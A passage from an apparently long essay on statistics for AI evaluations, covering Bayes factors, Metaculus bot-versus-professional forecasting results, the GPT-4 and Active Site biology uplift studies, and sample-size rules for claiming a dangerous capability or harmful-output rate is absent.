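| Half the probability on exact equality, the rest spread evenly over q | 0.54, with 0.44 left on equality |

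The third prior would suit two versions of one model separated by a minor update. The last prior would suit a change that may well have no effect, such as rewording the instructions. It makes little sense for models from two different companies, because nobody seriously believes their success rates are exactly equal.

### How much evidence is p = 0.05?

When "no effect" is a serious possibility, a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence against it. The statisticians Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a simple bound in 2001. For any p below about 0.37, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is at most

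1/(−e × p × ln p)

If there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1. If there is an effect, small p-values are more common. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger described this with the density ξ × p^(ξ − 1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values of ξ put more of the p-values near zero. They chose the ξ most favourable to an effect, which is −1/ln p. Substituting it into the density gives the bound.

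| p-value | Bayes factor for an effect, at most | A 10% prior rises to at most | A 50% prior rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | 1.5 | 14% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 21% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.005 | 14 | 61% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 86% | 98% |

A researcher who tests a trick with a one-in-ten prior chance of working and gets p = 0.05 should still think the trick probably doesn't work.

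In the earlier example of a company testing 100 changes to a model, a significant result had a Bayes factor of 16 because we knew only that p was below 0.05, a range that includes very small values. With the same 80% power (the chance that the test detects a real effect), a p-value of exactly 0.05 is only about 2.4 times as probable under a real effect as under none. A report that gives only "p < 0.05" therefore omits most of what a reader needs to judge the evidence.

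The bound assumes that the effect, if real, could have a range of sizes. Someone who predicted before the test that the first model would win exactly 70% of disagreements would get a Bayes factor of 5.2 from the 14-to-6 split, well over the bound of 1.5 in the table. Few people make predictions that precise, and choosing 70% after seeing the data doesn't count as a prediction. If the alternative hypothesis instead spreads probability evenly over all values of q, the Bayes factor is 1.3.

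### What the test leaves out

The bound matters less for two rival models, since exact equality was never likely. The trouble is that a test with enough questions will reject equality for almost any two models. Suppose two models disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 questions, and one is right on 1,050 of those and the other on 950. The gap is one point and p is about 0.025. That gap passes the threshold that the 8-point gap in the small test failed, although most buyers would care far more about 8 points. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *HiBayES* about their own data from AISI. They used about 8,000 answers to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on coding and reasoning, and the test statistic was 27, when about 2 is enough for significance. The gap was large, but a small fraction of it would also have been significant.

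The p-value also covers only one source of error, the luck of which questions were in the test. It doesn't cover contamination, for example, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose the first model had seen five of the 100 test questions, all among the 14 that it alone got right, and would otherwise have failed them. Without contamination, the split would be 9 to 6, which gives p = 0.61 and lowers the posterior probability from 0.96 to 0.77.

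The choice of prompt also adds uncertainty. If switching to an equally reasonable prompt typically shifts the gap by 5 points in either direction, the total uncertainty grows from 4.5 points to 6.7, and the 0.96 falls to about 0.88. The 5 points is an invented figure, and measuring the real one requires running several prompts. Bayesian methods have no advantage here unless the analyst includes these errors in the model.

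Using another language model to mark the answers adds a further source of error. Researchers often check this judge against some human ratings, report high agreement, and then run their tests on the judge's scores. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures, a level usually described as almost perfect. A judge's scores can match human ratings on nearly every answer and still be slightly too high for longer ones, which is enough to create a difference between two models' scores. Arawjo recommends having people mark a random sample of the answers, estimating the judge's bias from that sample, and correcting the whole comparison for it.

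The more pairs of models are compared, the more likely it is that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Nine models make 36 pairs. If all the models were equal and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 84%. Chandrahas used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35, and so on. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were significant in a standard test but not after the correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not run paired tests, which would probably have separated more of the models.

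Finally, the tester may decide when to stop based on the results so far. Someone who checks for significance after each of ten equal batches of questions, and stops at the first p below 0.05, will declare a difference between two equally good models about 19% of the time. Running "a few more questions to be sure" after seeing a result also makes a false difference more likely, even when the tester means well.

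### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has run one of the longest comparisons of AI with skilled people. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots answer the same set of about 90 to 100 questions about future events. On a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability/Pros' probability). A score of −20 means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was about 82% of the Pros' probability, and zero means the two teams did equally well.

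| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.04 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.08 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.94 |

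The Pros' lead was significant in the first season but not in the second, yet there was no good evidence that it had changed. The score moved by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 7.3, and a test of that change gives p = 0.74. A reader who looked only at the significance threshold would think that the bots had caught up in three months.

The bots' scores appeared to decline in the next two seasons. In its report on the fourth season, Metaculus cautioned that their true score might have been −15 all along. The four scores are consistent with this. Their weighted average is −14.9, and if the true score had not changed, scores at least this scattered would occur about 31% of the time. The first two seasons also had only yes-or-no questions, while the later ones added numerical and multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did worse.

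In 2026, however, the score rose by almost 19 points, or about four standard errors, from the fourth season to the fifth. Some of that rise could again come from the choice of questions, but sampling error alone is a very poor explanation.

For spring 2026, Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247 and added that the result "should not be confused with a tie". A one-sided p-value covers only results in one direction, here a lead for the Pros. With a flat prior, it converts into a 75% probability that the Pros were really ahead. The same calculation gives only about a 2% chance that their lead was more than 5 points. These two probabilities are much more informative than "not significant". Metaculus switched to a two-sided p-value in its summer report, so the spring figure to compare with the summer's 0.935 is 0.49, not 0.247.

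The verdict also depends on what the test measures. In the spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The difference in average scores across the 99 questions was not significant, but a test that counted only wins and losses would have given p below 0.01 in favour of the Pros. Metaculus had settled on average scores in earlier seasons, which is a good reason to trust the test based on them.

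### The parity claims of 2026

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people and AI were statistically tied at forecasting. The evidence included the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which individuals and bots compete on about 50 questions. People took the top two places, and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* the same month. ForecastBench mixes questions generated from data series with questions taken from prediction platforms. The paper bases its claim of parity on nonsignificant p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. But a weak test can miss a real difference. If these one-sided tests looked for a human lead, a flat prior implies a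 59% chance that superforecasters are still more accurate than Cassi's system and about an 85% chance that they are more accurate than the other two companies' systems. A system can therefore be "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters and still probably be worse. However, Cassi's system did rank above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms.

The superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute listed this as a caveat, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made it the main objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. It added that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams.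 It also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which matters because a system can be accurate by copying the market without showing much judgement of its own.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup by late August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had doubted a year earlier that such systems could compete. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) went further, saying that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that the Pro team was still 0.26 points ahead of the bot team in their summer contest, and that four Pros had beaten every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

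These results all fit the word "equal", but only some fit "beat". The Cup ranks individuals, and with hundreds of entrants on about 50 questions, luck strongly affects who comes near the top. ForecastBench uses an adjusted human score from two years earlier. The team contest deserves the most weight because it has the most recent human forecasts and lets the Pros discuss the questions. Combining its two 2026 seasons gives a score of −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. With a flat prior, there is about a 74% chance that the Pros are ahead, by a margin that would hardly matter to most users. All these results are for questions that resolve within months.

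### Intervals for small tests

A range for the size of a difference is more useful than a verdict on whether one exists, provided that the range reflects the real uncertainty. The usual formula is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve, so it can fail badly when there are few observations. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 on AISI's simulated network, which makes its estimated standard error zero and gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

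Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 questions to 100. The standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which METR uses for its time horizons, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

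Two simple replacements contained the true success rate close to the intended 95% of the time. Wilson's interval is centred on the success rate after adding roughly two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, which pulls it away from 0% and 100%. The Bayesian interval with a flat prior adds one of each. For 12 successes out of 12, Wilson's two-sided 95% interval runs from 76% to 100%, and the Bayesian one is almost the same. The choice hardly matters for a score of 70 out of 100, where Wilson's interval is 60% to 78% and the standard recipe's is 61% to 79%. The standard recipe is least accurate near 0% and 100%, where safety test results often fall.

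Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping had the right coverage at every size. To address the common concern about priors, they tested the flat prior on AI models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad. Its coverage generally remained at least as good as the standard method's.

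For two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian interval. Arawjo tested that method against several others and preferred an older one by Bonett and Price, which had better coverage in the worst cases and fewer false positives. The Bonett and Price method adds one imaginary win for each model and applies the usual formula. In the 70-against-62 example, it puts the first model's advantage between −1.0 and 16.7 points. This interval is a better summary than p = 0.115 because it shows that the first model could well be much better than the second, but not much worse.

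### Pooling benchmarks and repeated attempts

AI models usually take many tests, and analysing each one separately wastes information. AISI's HiBayES software fits hierarchical statistical models, which assume that results on related tests are similar but not identical. This moves each estimate towards the group average, and further when there is less data. Suppose an AI model typically scores about 60% on a family of tests, with a spread of 10 points between tests, and gets 9 out of 10 on a new one. A simple version of the method estimates its true rate on the new test at about 69%. If it had scored 900 out of 1,000, the estimate would be about 89%.

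Holm's correction handles multiple comparisons by setting a stricter threshold for every comparison, while a hierarchical model shrinks the extreme results most likely to be due to luck. A hierarchical model also keeps the largest test from dominating the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two test scores.

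Luettgau and colleagues also analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. As on METR's suite, most tasks produced either only successes or only failures. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate predicted the results much better than one that treated attempts as interchangeable. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but did not help o1 on hard tasks, a difference that a single average over all tasks would not show.

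Shrinking results towards the average assumes that the tests are similar enough to pool, which may not be true when a model has one unusual and dangerous skill. For that skill, an evaluator should also look at the raw result. Luettgau and colleagues propose declaring two models equivalent when the narrower of their two credible intervals lies wholly inside the wider one. But a model with only ten attempts has a very wide interval, which can easily contain a well-tested rival's, and the two would then count as equivalent only because one had too few attempts.

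When models get several attempts at each problem, many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues show in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable rankings when attempts are few. They recommend reporting the posterior for the success rate, with a credible interval. In simulations and on mathematics contest problems, this method reached a stable ranking with fewer attempts than pass@k. With a flat prior, it ranks models in the same order as their average scores, so its advantage over the average is the credible interval.

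Pass@k is still the right measure when one success is all that matters, as when an attacker can keep trying, but it is better to calculate it from the posterior. Suppose a model breaks into a system in 3 of 20 attempts. With a flat prior, the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts is 81%. But the 95% credible interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 36%, which corresponds to a pass@10 between 43% and 99%, and a report that gives only "pass@10 = 80%" leaves out that range.

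### Mayo's defence of error control

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who has long defended significance tests, does not think that a posterior probability is an improvement on them. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* applies her defence to AI. In her view, the main use of probability in statistics is to control how often a method leads to wrong conclusions, and data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed its flaws if it had any. Mayo blames the unreliable findings of recent decades on selective reporting and flexible stopping, and argues that Bayes factors offer no protection against either.

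Statisticians disagree about whether the decision to stop a test affects what its result means. For many Bayesians, 14 wins and 6 losses are the same evidence whether the tester planned 100 questions or stopped when the score looked good. Mayo objects that a tester who can continue indefinitely is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually, even if the two models are equal. The flat-prior posterior used above has the same weakness, because the probability it gives that one model is better will eventually pass 97.5% even if the models are exactly equal.

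A Bayes factor is more reliable under repeated checking than Mayo allows. If the tester fixes the alternative hypothesis in advance and the models are equal, the chance that the Bayes factor against equality ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks the results. So a Bayesian who gives equality some prior probability can stop at any time without often being misled.

Selection is harder to answer, and Mayo is right about it. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent benchmarks and publishes only the result most favourable to its own model. There is about a 40% chance that the published result will give a posterior probability above 97.5% that the company's model is better. In principle, Bayes' rule can handle this by treating the evidence as the best of 20 results, but readers can't make that adjustment if nobody tells them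 about the other 19. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing the data, gives them that information. For a comparison of models, the plan should fix the questions, prompts, number of attempts, main measure and stopping rule.

Mayo objects to a search through data only if it would have turned up something just as impressive had the claim been false. Police who search a DNA database for a match to a sample are also trying many hypotheses, but a false match is so rare that the search strengthens the conclusion.

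Researchers disagree about whether AI leaderboards pass that test. At the conference where Mayo presented these ideas, the philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that they don't, because competitors can submit repeatedly and adjust their systems to the public test data. Mayo replied that competitions hold back private data for the final ranking and limit the number of submissions. The computer scientist Ben Recht agreed that overfitting should happen in theory, but said he hadn't seen it in practice and couldn't explain why. Mayo remained unconvinced that climbing a leaderboard is the same fault as searching for significant p-values. The answer probably differs between contests with hidden test data and public benchmarks whose questions anyone can train on.

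Metaculus's contest shows that such safeguards can take little effort. It picks its ten-bot team by performance on questions that the Pros did not answer, then compares the teams on the questions that both answered. With 173 bots in the spring season, picking the ten that did best on the shared questions would have rewarded luck and could easily have turned the bot team's 1.25-point deficit into a lead.

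## Reading a null result: when "no significant difference" is informative

Metaculus warned readers not to treat its spring result as a tie, though little was at stake beyond the standing of some forecasting bots. The same mistake can be dangerous in safety research, because a company can cite "no significant difference" as a reason to release a model. That result may come from a study that would probably have found a harmful effect if there was one, or from a study too small to find one.

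Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, distinguishes these cases. If α is the significance threshold, a study of a tool with no effect gives a nonsignificant result with probability 1 − α. If the tool does have the effect, that probability is 1 − power. Dividing one by the other shows how strongly a bare null result counts against the effect:

Bayes factor against the effect = (1 − α)/(1 − power)

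With a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 in favor of no effect, which lowers a 50% prior that the effect exists to 17%. With 20% power the ratio is only 1.2, and the prior falls only to 46%. Power depends on the size of the effect, so the same null result can be good evidence against a large effect and almost no evidence against a small one. A confidence interval covers all effect sizes at once, since the data are compatible with effects inside it and count against those well outside it.

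### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The best-known dispute over a null result in AI safety began with OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use the internet and GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4. The study measured uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. On a 10-point accuracy scale, the average uplift was 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither result was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

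The verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI ran a separate test for each of five measures on each of five tasks in each of two groups, for a total of 50 tests. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI said the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

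Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the Bonferroni correction had hidden a real effect. The correction is meant for cases in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one worked. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people with GPT-4 would be more accurate, and could have tested it with a single comparison of total accuracy. Marcus also pointed out that each group had only 25 people, and that a nonsignificant result can't prove there is no effect.

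Marcus was right that the main test should not have been corrected for multiple comparisons. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected one-sided test has about 80% power to detect an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, its power falls to about 25%. OpenAI had reason to worry about false positives, since 50 independent tests of a useless tool would produce 2.5 "significant" results on average at the usual threshold. But that only justifies correcting the claims about particular tasks and measures.

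Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to be more able, it would tend to lead on every one. If the differences on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of leading on all five would be 1 in 6. Marcus also highlighted a task on which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would happen 17% of the time. Marcus also picked this task after seeing all the results, which is the kind of selection that corrections are meant to guard against.

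OpenAI acknowledged that the study could have detected only very large effects, and that in this field a false negative may do much more harm than a false positive. The phrase "at most a mild uplift" was still too strong, because it sets an upper limit, and a nonsignificant test doesn't establish one. Suppose the experts' total accuracy had only just reached p = 0.05 without the correction. The standard error would then be about 0.53, and a 90% confidence interval would run from zero to about 1.8 points. Nobody had established how much uplift would be dangerous, so OpenAI could not say whether 1.8 points would be.

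The scoring could also have concealed some uplift. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Walsh adds that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would have prevented most of this argument. Researchers should first decide on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it. They should report both raw and corrected p-values. To claim that an effect is absent, they should run an equivalence test, which uses one one-sided test to reject every effect above a preset upper limit and another to reject every effect below a preset lower limit. For a safety claim, only the upper limit matters. A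 small study then fails to support the claim of safety, whereas under the usual test a small study makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely.

### The Active Site trial

A much more realistic test came two years later from the research nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All had internet access, and 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks that together stand in for building a virus. The trial used harmless substitutes, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

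Four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, and the success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The p-value comes from a one-sided test for an advantage from LLMs. It means that if LLMs made no difference, at least four of the nine people who succeeded would be in the LLM group about 76% of the time. This is not the probability that LLMs made no difference.

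Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the LLM group would succeed. The tasks proved much harder than they expected. Based on the success rate observed without LLMs, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. By the formula above, "not significant" alone is evidence against a doubling by a factor of only 1.5, and against a tripling by a factor of 3.5.

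The counts are a little more informative than the finding of "no significant difference". A split of four to five is about 2.6 times more probable if LLMs had no effect than if they doubled the success rate, using the underlying success rate that best suits each hypothesis. That is still weak evidence. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 250 people in each group for 80% power, or about 440 for the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The trial of 153 people cost $1.9 million, though most of that was fixed cost.

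Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect large enough to be a safety concern. The upper limit of the trial's interval is 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices like these, although it doesn't rule out a doubling.

### One result, several forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success without LLMs and 27% with them. The table compares several predictions with the outcome. Its last column shows how many times less probable four successes in 77 would be if the LLM group's true success rate were the predicted rate rather than 5%.

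| Prediction | Without LLMs | With LLMs | Difference | Ratio | Times less probable than at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.1 | 140 billion |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 | 90 billion |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 | 260,000 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 | 76 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | |

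For the median forecast of 27%, the calculation is

(0.05/0.27)^4 × (0.95/0.73)^73 ≈ 260,000

Each of the four successes is evidence for a true rate of 27% over one of 5%, but the 73 failures far outweigh them. The chance of exactly four successes in 77 is about 20% if the true rate is 5%, and less than one in a million if it is 27%.

The figure of 260,000 overstates how wrong the forecasters were, for two reasons. First, it compares 27% with a rate of 5%, which nearly matches the result and is easy to pick after seeing the data. Comparing 27% with a rival that treats all rates as equally likely lowers the factor to about 17,000. Second, the forecasters didn't claim that the rate was exactly 27%. Someone who expected about 27%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, would have given the actual result a probability of 1.4%. That is only 14 times less than the 20% it has at a rate of 5%, which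 makes the forecast poor but not absurd.

The trial contradicts every percentage-point difference predicted in the table, although it contradicts the superforecasters' prediction only narrowly. Yet every predicted ratio lies inside the trial's interval. So few people succeeded in either group that the ratio was hard to measure, while the difference could hardly have been large. The trial therefore refutes the prediction that LLMs would enable another 15 novices in every 100 to succeed, but not the prediction that they would double a novice's chances.

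The right measure depends on the decision. The difference is the better guide to how many more novices like these could do the work, but the ratio may be more useful for predicting results with easier tasks or more time, where more people would succeed without AI.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, argued in a post for METR (2026) that the result was very informative because it surprised most experts and established how often novices succeed without AI, which had been in dispute. The surprise was partly about that baseline, since the median forecast for the internet-only group was nearly twice the actual rate. The result only slightly changed most forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

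### What pooling the tasks assumes

Completing all three tasks is a demanding standard, and counting only the people who met it leaves out most of what happened in the laboratory. The LLM group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% without LLMs (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended enough sessions, the gap was significant (p = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable, because dropping people after randomisation can make the two groups differ in other ways. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would be significant.

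To combine the evidence, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model after seeing the data. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability of a positive effect.

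With flat priors, the main outcome alone gives about a 37% probability that LLMs helped. Pooling raises this to 77.8% by using results on the separate tasks to inform the estimate for the whole sequence. This is reasonable if the effects on different tasks are similar, which the model assumes while allowing some variation. But five tasks provide little information about how much the effects vary, so the prior for that variation matters. One of the five was a warm-up exercise that about 80% of participants passed, and help with such an exercise may not carry over to the hardest step.

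The estimate of 1.42 also applies to a single task. If LLMs multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three tasks, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of completing all three would be 2.9 times as high, so a modest gain per task can produce a large gain overall. The model's direct estimate for the whole sequence is a better measure of that overall gain.

Participants with LLMs were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Like Marcus's five coin flips, the steps are not independent. The same people did them all, and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A separate model of how far people got gave an 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The evidence supports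 that conclusion if "large" means well over a doubling, but a small benefit is more likely than none.

The conclusion also applies only to these users and these models. About 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for help with troubleshooting, and Righetti suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better in cell culture. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues analysed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the 2025 models themselves frequently gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. The trial should therefore have much less influence on an estimate for today's models. A separate study of computer-based tasks had already found substantial uplift for novices.

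### No successes in n trials

Many safety claims concern what a model can do without any human participants. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. These failures put an easily calculated upper limit on the model's success rate, but they don't prove that it can't do the task.

If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

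(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 60 failures, this gives a bound of about 5%. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 4.9%, and the Bayesian credible bound with a flat prior is almost the same. Sixty failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds once in every 21 attempts, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

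The number of trials needed grows quickly as the rate that matters gets smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which evaluators try to make models produce harmful output. If a model produces no harmful outputs from 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the upper bound on its true rate is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass that test 59% of the time. Keeping the chance of a false pass below 5% takes 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%.

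Kaur also shows that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure of the safeguards. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of 14. A single failure proves that the model can produce harmful outputs, but it still favours the lower rate by a factor of 7, because a model with a 1% rate would have produced about five. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record is almost no evidence, favouring the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3.

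All these numbers are correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten at each of six tasks. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as about 32 independent trials, and the bound rises from 5% to roughly 9%. If the model either always solves a given task or always fails it, as happened with most tasks in METR's suite, they provide only as much as six, and the bound is 39%. Reports often leave out the information readers need to make this adjustment. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts but had sampled five responses to each prompt. The report did not give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often users would see one.

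### Tests for an absent capability

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the machine learning conference ICML, turns the rule into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p0, the lowest success rate that would be dangerous. The evaluator may then claim the capability is absent only by rejecting the null hypothesis that the model's success rate is at least p0. With k successes in n trials, the p-value is the chance of k or fewer successes if the true rate is exactly p0.

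With a threshold of 5% and no successes in 60 trials, the p-value is 0.95^60, or 0.046, so the claim just passes. A single success raises the p-value to 0.19. Allowing for some successes requires more trials but increases the test's power, which here is the chance that a safe model passes.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
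| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

A sequential test can reduce the cost. After every trial, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far are at the dangerous rate p0 and at a lower, acceptable rate p1, and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula for Wald's version, which dates from the 1940s. With S successes in n trials, the running score is

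L = S × ln(p1/p0) + (n − S) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

To limit both kinds of error to about 5%, the evaluator declares the capability absent when L reaches ln(19), or 2.94, and stops without that conclusion when L falls to −2.94. With p0 at 5% and p1 at 1%, each failure by the model adds 0.041 to L and each success subtracts 1.61, so one success cancels 39 failures. If the model never succeeds, the evaluator declares the capability absent after 72 trials. A model with a true success rate of 1% needs about 107 trials on average, about 40% fewer than the 181 in the fixed test of similar reliability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report the same percentage as the maximum saving from their sequential test. Because the stopping rule is part of the design, checking after every trial doesn't produce the false results described earlier for significance tests.

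The choice of p1 strongly affects how many trials the test needs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on testing automated cars, calls one method of choosing the alternative hypothesis arbitrary, even though the choice greatly affects the amount of testing. If p1 in the example above were 2.5% instead of 1%, a model would need 114 failures in a row to pass instead of 72. The evaluator should therefore fix and publish both rates before starting.

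Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. Suppose an evaluator wants to declare ten capabilities absent, with at most a 5% chance that any of the ten declarations is wrong. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each to 0.005, which raises the number of clean trials needed from 59 to 104. The correction makes it harder to establish whichever claim has to be proven. Here that claim is that a model is safe, whereas in OpenAI's study it was that a model was dangerous.

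Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited claims that a capability was absent had too little data to meet the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, a developer that reports 20 failures and concludes that a capability is "not a concern" has shown only that the success rate is below about 14%.

### Why weak elicitation breaks the inference

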